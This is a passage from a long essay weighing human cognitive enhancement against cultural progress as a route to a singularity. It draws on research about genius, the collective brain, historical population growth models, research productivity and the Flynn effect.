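A few exceptional people may matter more than a high average, because everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. In mathematics, for example, only one person has to find a proof. If some problems are too hard for anyone below a certain level, adding people of ordinary ability will not solve them. Chance alone would produce about one person at Benson-Tilsen's target in a trillion births.

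Ashby's theory of intelligence suggests why adding researchers might not help. He argued that ideas are easy to produce and that genius consists in choosing between them. A 13-symbol equation, with each symbol drawn from a set of 50, is one of about 10 billion trillion possible strings. Random collisions between air molecules constantly spell out this equation in some code, but this doesn't make air intelligent, because the collisions produce all the wrong strings just as readily. On this view, a thousand extra researchers with ordinary judgement would mostly add to the ideas that someone has to sort.

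Scientific output is very uneven. Alfred Lotka counted papers in chemistry and physics for *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926) and found that the number of authors fell roughly with the square of the number of papers they published, so for every hundred people who published one paper, about one published ten. This unevenness doesn't prove that ability is the cause, because early success also brings money, students and better colleagues.

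Studies that measure ability in childhood or adolescence avoid some of this problem. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson and colleagues, 2010) discusses people who had scored in the top 1 per cent in mathematics by about age 13. The top quarter of this group went on to earn more doctorates and patents and to publish more than the bottom quarter, so the benefits of ability did not level off above some threshold. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed contestants from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each extra point, out of 42, went with 2.6 per cent more mathematics papers and 4.5 per cent more citations later in life. But contestants from poorer countries published much less than equally high scorers from rich ones, which suggests that the world wastes a good deal of exceptional talent that it could use without enhancing anyone.

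None of these studies covers people far beyond the existing range, or every kind of problem. The writer Richard Hanania, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (2023), thinks some problems are so hard that more intelligence hardly helps. He expects someone with an IQ of 120 to make more sense than someone with an IQ of 80 on how the United States could bring democracy to China, but writes, "I'm not sure a 160 IQ gets you more than a 120 IQ." Benson-Tilsen wants geniuses partly for problems like this, such as designing a government or making the first AGI safe, where people get only one or a few attempts and have to rely on foresight. The evidence from mathematics is least useful for such problems, because mathematicians can check a proof and try again. It is more relevant to hastening a singularity, since researchers in AI and genetics can also test many of their ideas.

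### Experiments on people are slow

Perhaps the most serious objection to enhancing human minds is that AI research is cheaper and faster. Engineers can test a change to an AI system and undo it, whereas a child from an embryo selected today will not do research for at least twenty years. In the call for projects *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification*, Benson-Tilsen admits that germline methods are harder to refine by trial and error than engineering methods, and that they can benefit only future children.

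The objection is weaker on cost than on speed. The 2024 overview gives a very rough estimate that one germline method, if it worked, could produce a suitable cell for $100,000 in a few months. At that price, $1 billion would pay for 10,000 such cells, and leading AI companies spend far more than that each year. Researchers can also replace some genetic experiments by comparing people's genomes with their test scores, because billions of people already carry different combinations of genes. But these comparisons can't show whether a child with an unprecedented combination of variants would be healthy, which would become clear only over time.

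Supporters have two replies to the concern about speed. The first, from the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, is that brain implants or signalling molecules could in theory work much sooner because adults could use them, though these are among the methods Benson-Tilsen trusts least. The second is that AGI may be further away than most people in the field expect. In an *FAQ* about genetic engineering and AGI, Benson-Tilsen uses the term only for systems that have fluid intelligence and can improve themselves, and thinks these probably don't exist yet. If they are 40 or 50 years away, a generation of enhanced children would have time to grow up and help build them. But if AI keeps improving at anything like its recent pace, it will probably pass the human level while those children are still at school.

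## The case that cultural progress is enough

Human brains have changed little over the period in which human power has grown most. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) reports that fossil skulls suggest the brain stopped expanding at least 200,000 years ago, and that it has shrunk somewhat in the last 20,000. Since the expansion stopped, people have gone from stone tools to vaccines and spacecraft. The obvious explanation is culture, because each generation learned what earlier ones had worked out and added a little, without anyone redesigning the mind. The Uehiro Centre's *A Second Human Singularity?*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, suggests that humans may already have had a singularity, set off when people realised that others have minds and so became much better at teaching and learning.

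People draw two conclusions from this history. The strong thesis is that culture alone will bring about a singularity, without redesigned brains or AI. The weak thesis is that culture can produce the science needed to build AI without enhancing people, and that AI will then bring about the singularity.

The history does not prove the strong thesis. If brains stayed the same, better brains can't explain the growth, but the brains people had could still have limited its speed. Skull size is also a crude measure, because the brain's wiring could have kept changing after skull size stabilized.

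### The collective brain

The best-developed theory of how culture produces innovation comes from Joseph Henrich, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, and Michael Muthukrishna, a psychologist at the London School of Economics. They call a society a collective brain, meaning that its inventiveness depends more on how many people share and recombine ideas than on individual genius. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) argues that innovations don't need heroic geniuses any more than a thought needs one particular neuron. New ideas come from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of existing ideas. They come faster when more people are in contact, when people copy one another accurately, and when they differ enough to have something to exchange.

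More contact is not always better, because a well-connected society can settle on an early winner before anyone has had time to improve the alternative. Henrich and Muthukrishna illustrate this with electric cars, which made up over a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900. Ford's Model T then beat them on price and range, and they largely disappeared from American roads for a century.

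Culture also makes individuals better at thinking. Many societies traditionally counted "one, two, three, many". A child who has learned fractions and decimals can solve problems that the cleverest adults in such a society could not. The wheel may have been invented only once, but anyone who had seen a cart could copy the idea, and people later used it in mills and clocks. Scores on some IQ tests rose sharply in rich countries over the last century, far too quickly for genes to be the cause. In this sense, schools have already enhanced human intelligence without changing the brain's design.

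Henrich and Muthukrishna's main historical evidence against the importance of genius is that different people often invent the same thing independently, as happened with calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection. This shows that no single inventor was indispensable, but ability may still have mattered, since Newton and Leibniz, who each invented calculus, were both exceptionally able. Muthukrishna goes further in LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), saying that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart". Agarwal and Gaule's study of Mathematical Olympiad contestants suggests that both ability and surroundings matter.

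### Clever people without the right culture

In 1846 two British ships under Sir John Franklin became stuck in the ice at King William Island. The crews were well equipped and Franklin was on his fourth Arctic trip, but they all died in a place that the local Netsilik Inuit considered rich in resources. About fifty years later the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there and survived, because the Netsilik taught him how. The philosopher Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, uses the story to argue against what he calls the Martian model, named after the film *The Martian*, in which a stranded astronaut survives by reasoning everything out. Members of an expedition across Australia in 1861 copied the way Aboriginal people made cakes from nardoo seeds but left out the roasting. The cakes filled their stomachs but deprived them of vitamin B, which probably hastened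 their deaths.

Levy concludes that people owe their success mainly to cumulative culture, which over generations produces skills that nobody could invent alone. Children seem to prefer copying to working things out. In one experiment, adults used a rake the wrong way round to pull sweets towards them, so that many slipped between the prongs. The children copied the adults, while chimpanzees turned the rake over and did better.

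Levy applies this to AI by arguing that a machine with great intelligence and no culture might achieve much less than people expect. The explorers are only weak evidence for this, because what human intelligence can't do in a few hungry months is a poor guide to what a far better or faster mind could do. Levy admits that his argument isn't decisive. He also sees no reason why AI systems couldn't take part in culture, and expects that they could then improve it in a "cultural ratchet" alongside or instead of an intelligence explosion. Today's AI systems learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are much closer to this case than to a machine with no culture. Levy's paper is therefore a good argument that AI needs culture, but it doesn't show that cultural progress would be enough without AI.

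### Self-improvement by a whole civilisation

François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read, and children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence at all. Chollet concluded that most of what we call intelligence is in books, tools and institutions. Billions of people adding to these over thousands of years may eventually build a superhuman AI, but he thought that no single AI could then design a better one, just as no single human can.

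The science fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 essay in The New Yorker. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes him as saying that an intelligence explosion seems less plausible the more one examines its hidden assumptions. Chiang thinks self-improvement happens at the level of civilisation as a whole, not individuals, and even the critical reply *Until Its Time Comes* mostly accepts this. Calculus, for example, did not make Newton's brain any better, but it let everyone who learned it solve new problems, some of which led to more mathematics.

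Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). His best example is AlphaGo Zero, which played against itself for three days and surpassed all the knowledge of Go that human players had built up over many generations. He also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people working together online, which suggests that human brains don't combine very efficiently. As for the children raised without culture, he points out that the visual cortex also fails to develop without light. This shows that the brain needs certain input while it grows, not that most of its ability comes from outside.

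Games are a favourable case for Yudkowsky because a program can check immediately and at no cost whether it has won, while scientists can rarely test their ideas so easily. But to answer Chollet, who wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process", he only needs to show that faster thinking would speed up AI research somewhat. Yudkowsky imagines making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same. He guesses that progress might then be 50 times faster, because the researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results. The figure is invented, but it's hard to believe there would be no gain at all.

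Chollet's essay also raises a serious problem for the strong thesis. He believed that civilisation's self-improvement has produced only linear progress, and that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years. In the growth equation this corresponds to an exponent of zero, meaning that progress doesn't speed up as knowledge accumulates. If he is right, culture might eventually lead to AI, but it would never lead to a singularity by itself. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science, though he blames bureaucracy, and replies that the world economy has grown exponentially. But if a singularity means runaway growth, exponential growth would not be enough for the strong thesis either.

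### Is anything beyond human understanding?

A different argument for leaving minds alone is that they already have no upper limit. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, starts from the fact that any universal computer can carry out every computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. He regards thinking as a kind of computation, so he concludes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", except for differences of speed and memory that technology could remove. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* he rejects the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. If the trouble is speed or memory, he replies, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If it is something else, he says, Rees is in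 effect claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural.

Readers in the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* object that carrying out a computation is not the same as understanding it. One points out that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without knowing what they were for. Another says that limited memory may make some theories impossible for people to understand. A computer can store a theory too large for anyone to hold in mind, but it's unclear that any person would then understand it.

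On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked Deutsch how his theory could be true when some people struggle with simple tasks and could hardly explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that if 24 per cent of the population have such a difficulty, the fault must be in their software, not their hardware. This is a poor argument, because short-sightedness is more common than that and is a hardware fault.

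Even if Deutsch is right, his argument is about what people can understand, not how quickly they can understand it, and a singularity depends on speed. A person with a pencil could in principle perform every step that a modern computer takes in a second, but would need many lifetimes. Deutsch expects the technology that speeds up AI to speed up human thought too, but anything that did this inside the head would be cognitive enhancement.

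Deutsch's account of prehistory gives better support to cultural progress. He holds that early humans could already think creatively, since children have to guess what adults are doing in order to learn from them. Yet they made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. He blames cultures that survived by having people copy them exactly, and that punished anyone who tried something new. He thinks population can't be the biggest factor, because ancient Athens achieved so much more than the rest of the world at the time. Whatever caused the long delay, it suggests that the same kind of brain can produce almost no progress or a great deal, depending on the society around it. If societies still suppress many good ideas, better institutions might speed up progress a lot. But the delay also shows that culture doesn't accelerate just because people can think creatively.

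### Memes and the global brain

Some writers describe cultural progress as a form of evolution. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), by analogy with "gene". The psychologist Susan Blackmore calls genes the first replicator and memes the second. She argues that technology is becoming a third, which she has tentatively named "temes". Novella explains in *Memes and the Singularity* that people still have to choose and copy the information in a book, whereas computers have begun to copy, select and recombine information by themselves. Blackmore's example is a search engine that passes its results to other programs. Novella finds the idea interesting but doubts that anyone could say when the process had become independent of people.

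Commenters on Novella's article object that ideas, unlike genes, don't come in separate units, and that what an idea means depends on a person's other ideas, so two people may use the same word without sharing a meme. A defender replies that memes still help explain why a catchy song spreads, since nobody could work out the song from the singer's genes. But memes don't guarantee progress, because a false or useless idea can also spread by being catchy. For memes to drive a singularity, people would need institutions, such as experiments and markets, that make useful ideas spread better than useless ones.

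The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen combines people and machines in what he calls the global brain. He compares people and computers to neurons and the internet to the connections between them. If software strengthens the links that people find useful and lets others fade, the network can learn, roughly as a brain does, without anyone redesigning the people in it. This is close to Vinge's idea of a network that wakes up. But Heylighen and Blackmore both rely on computers doing more and more of the work, so neither supports the claim that cultural progress alone is enough.

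### Were earlier intelligence explosions social?

The most recent version of the cultural argument appears in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, three researchers at Google. They say that the usual picture of a single huge mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong, and that earlier "intelligence explosions" came from new kinds of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language then let knowledge build up across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, had no idea what the system did for the economy.

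They expect the next explosion to involve eight billion people and hundreds of billions of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), working together in constantly changing groups. An agent with a hard problem might make copies of itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. Progress would depend on good institutions for these groups as much as on better models.

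The evidence includes an experiment on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two AI models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their reasoning often reads like an argument among several people, with one voice proposing an idea and another questioning it. When the researchers strengthened this tendency, accuracy on hard problems improved. Nobody had trained the models to argue with themselves, and the tendency also grows in other models when training rewards only correct answers. This is good evidence that debate helps reasoning, but it also suggests that one AI system can conduct the whole debate alone, which makes a society of separate minds seem less necessary.

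Evans and colleagues support the idea that culture would drive an intelligence explosion, but not that culture alone would be enough, because most of the minds in the future they describe are artificial. They also use "intelligence explosion" more loosely than Good did, since they apply it to writing, which made societies more capable without producing better minds.

### How much culture can do alone

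The weak thesis has the better evidence. People with ordinary brains built today's AI systems, using mathematics, computers and methods that earlier people had developed. Much of this work had other purposes. The blog post *The Singularitarian's burden* points out that graphics chips designed for video games turned out to be good for heavy computing, and argues that people have brought a singularity closer for almost every reason except wanting one. This history is a good reason to think that enhancement isn't necessary for AI, but it doesn't show that enhanced researchers would have taken just as long.

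The strong thesis requires culture to keep accelerating while each brain stays the same size. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple model of why this might be difficult. A group has M fields of knowledge to learn, and each person has a limited brain capacity, b. If each person specialises in one field, they reach a skill of b, but specialists in different fields have no knowledge in common and find it hard to work together. If everyone studies every field, they understand one another but reach a skill of only b/M in each, which is a tenth of a specialist's skill when there are ten fields. A larger population can specialise more but is harder to coordinate.

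Schools and better communication can help only up to a point. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues mention that students without a doctorate usually learn no mathematics from after 1900, and longer schooling delays people's most productive years. They see more promise in diversity, because different ideas can combine in almost unlimited ways. But Ashby's objection applies here too, since most of those combinations will be useless and somebody has to find the good ones. In their model a larger b would also help, because experts in one field could still know enough about others to cooperate. Muthukrishna helped develop the model, so even a leading advocate of the collective brain has modeled it with individual brains as a limit.

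### The chimpanzee reply

The main reply to the argument from unchanged brains is that a brain able to hold a culture had to evolve first. Human brains are about three and a half times as large as those of chimpanzees. Henrich and Muthukrishna accept that human ancestors gained 56 billion neurons over about two million years, though they think the extra neurons were mainly for learning from others and teaching them. Culture and brains grew together, because useful knowledge provided the extra food that a larger brain needed, and a larger brain could hold more knowledge. Muthukrishna and Henrich also list "smart ancestors" among the conditions that made this joint growth more likely, since the first individuals had to discover something worth copying.

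Chimpanzees have traditions, but they rarely build on them. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* (2016), Davis, Vale and colleagues taught 19 captive chimpanzees an inefficient way to get food, then let some of them watch another chimpanzee use a better one. Most kept to the old way while it still worked. When it became much less efficient, nine of those that had seen the better method switched to it, so they could learn it but usually saw no reason to. Chimpanzees that have not grown up among humans generally don't copy unfamiliar actions, according to *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions*. Those raised by people do better. Washoe, a chimpanzee brought up by researchers, learned many American Sign Language signs, and her adopted son Loulis picked up some of them from her and other chimpanzees. But no group of apes has taken what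 humans taught it and developed it further over generations.

Humans differ less from other animals than scientists once thought. Bumblebees can learn from one another a task too complex for any of them to work out alone, and humpback whale songs become more complex over time (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024). Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, therefore argue that accumulation is not special to humans. They think human culture is special because it can go on varying without any obvious limit, and they look for the explanation in how human minds work.

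If they are right, supporters of culture have a good answer to the chimpanzee reply. Evolution may have had to change the brain once to make open-ended culture possible, but humans have already passed that point and might not need another change. Deutsch's view that people can understand anything understandable would lead to the same answer. Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson in his MIRI reply to Chollet. The smartest chimpanzees can't build rockets, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that no animal with a somewhat different brain ever would. There could be another such threshold above us, and we might be no more able to recognise it than chimpanzees were to recognise ours. Even if there isn't, a brain that learned faster or held more information might reach the same discoveries sooner.

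## Can progress accelerate without better or more minds?

Progress has accelerated for thousands of years while human brains stayed much the same, but the number of people rose from a few million to more than eight billion. Population growth is now slowing. If the acceleration came from having more people, culture may be unable to sustain it with a population that levels off or shrinks.

### A population curve that went to infinity

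In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had collected 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years and found a formula that fitted them with a typical error of about 7 per cent:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

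N is the population and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. The estimated date had a margin of error of 5.5 years, so naming a particular day, 13 November, was a joke. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) says that it was von Foerster's birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really expect an infinite population.

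The formula was based on the idea that a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive, because people can communicate and cooperate. Fruit flies in a jar, by contrast, multiply until crowding slows them down. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of people, the growth exponent p is 2, which is close to the 2.01 implied by the fitted curve.

The table compares the curve with what happened. The actual figures up to 1980 are ones Kremer (1993) used in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and the later figures are rounded United Nations estimates.

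| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth on the curve | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

In 1960 the real population was growing even faster than von Foerster's formula required. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. By 1968 the population was so far above the curve that the curve did not overtake it until the 1990s, so the forecast looked good for decades after the trend had ended. The mathematician Joel Cohen, quoted in *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, says von Foerster's picture was correct just when it stopped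 being correct. At the start of 2026 the formula gave 205 billion people, about 25 times the real number.

### More people, more ideas, more food

Von Foerster's formula describes a pattern without explaining it in detail. Kremer derived nearly the same pattern from a few assumptions about food and inventions:

1. Land is fixed, so adding people lowers income per person. In symbols, income per person is y = A × P^(α−1), where A is the level of technology, P is the population and α is a number below 1.
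2. Population grows until income falls back to the level at which births and deaths balance. Better technology therefore leads to more people and not to richer ones. If land's share of output, 1 − α, is one third, a 10 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports 33 per cent more people.
3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore grows at the rate g × P, where g is research productivity per person.
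4. Putting these together, population grows at the rate g × P / (1 − α), so doubling the population doubles its growth rate.

The third step is the simplest form of the collective brain idea, because inventing a plough takes the same effort whether a thousand or a billion people use it.

The model fits the broad pattern. In Kremer's data, population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, by about 0.04 per cent a year from then until AD 1, and by about 0.07 per cent a year from AD 1 to 1600. But anything else that sped up technology over the same period, such as writing or trade, could have produced a similar pattern. Kremer therefore looked for societies that had developed separately.

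When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with cities and elaborate calendars, followed by mainland Australia and then Tasmania, whose people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, had died out. The probability of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order by chance is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

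This evidence is suggestive, but five cases can't separate the effect of population from other advantages of a large continent, such as having more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also predicts the order of population densities better than the densities themselves. When Kremer set g to match the Old World's population density in 1500, the model predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the 0.36 in his data.

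### Why the loop broke

Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts to new technology at once, but people can have only so many children. As technology improved faster, population could no longer keep up, and income per person began to rise. At first, richer people had more surviving children. Beyond a certain income they had fewer, partly because time spent on children meant giving up higher wages and parents spent more on educating each child. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (2025) dates the change in world population growth to about 1970 and suggests that rising education may have caused it.

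So the loop broke because it made people rich, not because food ran out. Better technology still makes people richer, but it no longer produces more inventors. The latest UN projection, reported in Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), is that world population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then fall.

Growth in total economic output has held up better than population growth, because people have continued to get richer. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) fitted a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, allowing for random shocks such as plagues. The growth rate rose roughly with output to the power 0.55, which corresponds to a growth exponent of 1.55. When extended from 2019, the model implies that output will almost certainly become infinite at some point, with a median year of 2047.

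Roodman does not take this literally, because natural resources or some other limit would intervene. He thinks the result shows that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could either grow enormously or collapse. The model also fits recent history poorly. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of the simulated histories, while growth since 1990 has been slower than earlier data would suggest. Using population instead of output moves the median date from 2047 to 2175.

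### Were earlier centuries really accelerating?

Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, and *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The paper finds almost no evidence that growth sped up steadily before the Industrial Revolution. Growth might instead have been slow and irregular for thousands of years and then jumped once. In that case, the smooth curve towards infinity would be partly a product of how historians filled gaps in the data.

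In the discussion that followed, one commenter accepted that the data for AD 1 to 1500 were too poor to use but pointed out that growth also accelerated after 1500, when the records are better. Roodman, commenting on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy. He said any positive relationship of this form is enough for the curve to reach infinity eventually. He was open to the idea that growth comes in jumps, but argued that jumps can also lead to a singularity if each is larger and arrives sooner than the last. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* takes a middle position, calling the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

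Whichever side of this dispute is right, ancient history does not show that a fixed number of people can make progress at an ever faster rate. On Kremer's account, progress accelerated because population did, and population growth has slowed, while on Garfinkel's there was no long acceleration to continue. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth theory together with the fall in birth rates can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of income per person in leading economies over the last 150 years.

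### Ideas are getting harder to find

The most direct test is to compare how many people do research with how much progress they make. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) divided the growth rate of productivity by the effective number of researchers, which they calculated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. In the United States, the effective number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity has grown more slowly. Growth per researcher has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving roughly every 13 years. Computer chips show the same pattern. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) mention agriculture and drug development as other fields where steady progress has taken more and more work.

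Measuring research by the *percentage* it adds to productivity each year can explain only a small part of the decline. If every invention added a fixed amount to productivity, the percentage would fall as productivity rose, even if people were as inventive as ever, but US productivity has risen by far less than 41-fold since the 1930s. The percentage is also the relevant measure for a singularity, since even exponential growth requires it to stay constant.

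Jones's standard equation shows what this means for acceleration:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ set to 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 3.1 for the US economy. If the number of researchers stays constant, the growth exponent p is 1 − 3.1, or −2.1, which is below the zero implied by Chollet's claim of linear progress. Each doubling of technology would then cut its growth rate by a factor of almost nine. As Ord points out, any β above zero rules out even exponential growth when population is constant.

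Kremer's model explains how progress could accelerate for thousands of years even as ideas became harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, it yields a smaller percentage improvement than the last. But as long as better technology still produces more people, the population growth rate remains proportional to P^(2/3), where P is population, so growth keeps accelerating. The extra people more than made up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but this effect began to disappear once birth rates fell.

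### What happens if there are fewer people?

Jones examined how a shrinking population would affect economic growth in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). Most theories of growth assume a constant or rising population, but many countries now have too few births to replace their people. If low birth rates spread worldwide and persist, the supply of new ideas shrinks with the population. Jones calls the outcome an "empty planet", where living standards stop rising while the population gradually disappears.

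Suppose that technology is growing at 2 per cent a year when population begins to fall by 1 per cent a year, and that the number of researchers falls with it. Technology then eventually levels off, rather than growing infinitely as it would in a singularity. If ideas don't get harder to find, it levels off at e², or about 7.4, times its starting level. With β at 3, it reaches only 1.9 times that level.

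The calculation depends on birth rates staying low for centuries, which nobody can predict. It also holds fixed the share of people who do research and how well they do it, though better institutions could change both.

### Do larger groups invent more?

If people learned more from one another, a population of constant size might progress like a growing one. Several experiments have tested whether the number of people someone can learn from affects progress.

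In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had players make arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. The arrowhead was simple, but the net took more steps and was easy to get wrong. Players worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and could learn from other members of their group. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned at the start, improved the designs more often and were more likely to keep both skills.

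Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2013) obtained a similar result in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*. Ten "generations" of people learned to use image-editing software. Skill rose steadily across generations when people could study the work of five predecessors, but not when they could study only one. In a second experiment, which began with experts at tying knots, skill declined faster when people had one teacher than when they had five.

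Groups can even improve a technology without understanding why it works. For *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Derex and other colleagues asked chains of people to adjust weights on a wheel so that it would roll down a track faster. Each person could see the previous person's last designs. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the later participants understood the physics no better than the first. This supports Henrich and Muthukrishna's claim that culture can produce solutions that none of its members could explain.

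But more people don't always help. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Nicolas Fay and colleagues had chains of people make paper aeroplanes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. The planes improved over the generations with one or two predecessors but not with four. The researchers think four planes were too many to study at once, so people copied them less accurately. If so, the limit was how much each person could attend to, which better communication does not increase.

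All these experiments use small groups and last a few hours at most. They show that losing contact with other people is harmful and that going from one teacher to five can help a lot. They provide little evidence about the effect of going from a billion people online to five billion, since nobody can learn from more than a tiny fraction of either number.

### Fishing tools in Oceania

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) looked for the same effect in ten real island societies by comparing their traditional fishing tools. Islands are useful for this because they have clear boundaries, and these had similar environments and related cultures. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations also tended to have tools with more parts.

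The relationship between population and the number of kinds of tool is noisy. Yap had 43 kinds and the Trobriand Islands only 19, although the Trobriands had more people. The number of kinds also rises much more slowly than population. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only 5.5 times as many kinds of tool, or about 24 per cent more for each doubling of the population.

Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) dispute the idea that larger populations develop more complex cultures in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. The theoretical models often assume that learners can find and copy the most skilled person in the population, but children in small societies learn mostly from their parents and other close relatives. Studies of hunter-gatherers have generally found no link between population size and tool complexity, which seems to depend more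 on how risky the environment is. Henrich and other supporters replied that what matters is how many people share information, which may be very different from a tribe's census size.

That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody recorded how many people shared information in most past societies. The direction of causation in Oceania is also uncertain, since better fishing tools could have fed more people. Kremer's model predicts causation in both directions. The experiments make it likely that contact helps invention, but the field evidence leaves the size of the effect in real societies very uncertain.

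### Higher test scores

Culture might also make up for a lack of extra people by making each person more capable. The twentieth-century rise in IQ scores is known as the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in 14 countries in 1987. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015), Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from nearly four million people in 31 countries and found that scores rose by about 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013. The gains were larger on abstract puzzles (about 4.1 points) than on tests of knowledge and vocabulary (about 2.1).

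At face value, an average person in 2013 would have scored about 129 by the standards of 1909, in the top 3 per cent. By today's standards, the average person in 1909 would have scored about 71, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Neither score is a believable measure of how well people could think in general. Flynn attributed the rise to modern schools and jobs, which train people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases, the skills the tests reward.

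For research, the number of very high scorers may matter more than the average score. Thomas Teasdale and David Owen (1989) found in Danish military data that scores had risen mostly among the less able, while the proportion of very high scorers had hardly changed. However, Jonathan Wai and Martha Putallaz found in *The Flynn effect puzzle* (2011) that the top 5 per cent of American pupils had also gained, mainly in mathematics and other non-verbal tests.

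The trend has also reversed in some countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, used the scores of Norwegian men who took a test for military service. Scores rose by almost three points between men born in 1962 and men born in 1975, then fell by about as much among those born over the next 15 years or so. The same rise and fall appeared when they compared brothers. This rules out the theory that scores fell because less intelligent parents were having more children, and immigration can't explain the fall either. The cause must be environmental, such as changes in schools or in how young people spend their time, so culture can evidently lower measured ability as well as raise it.

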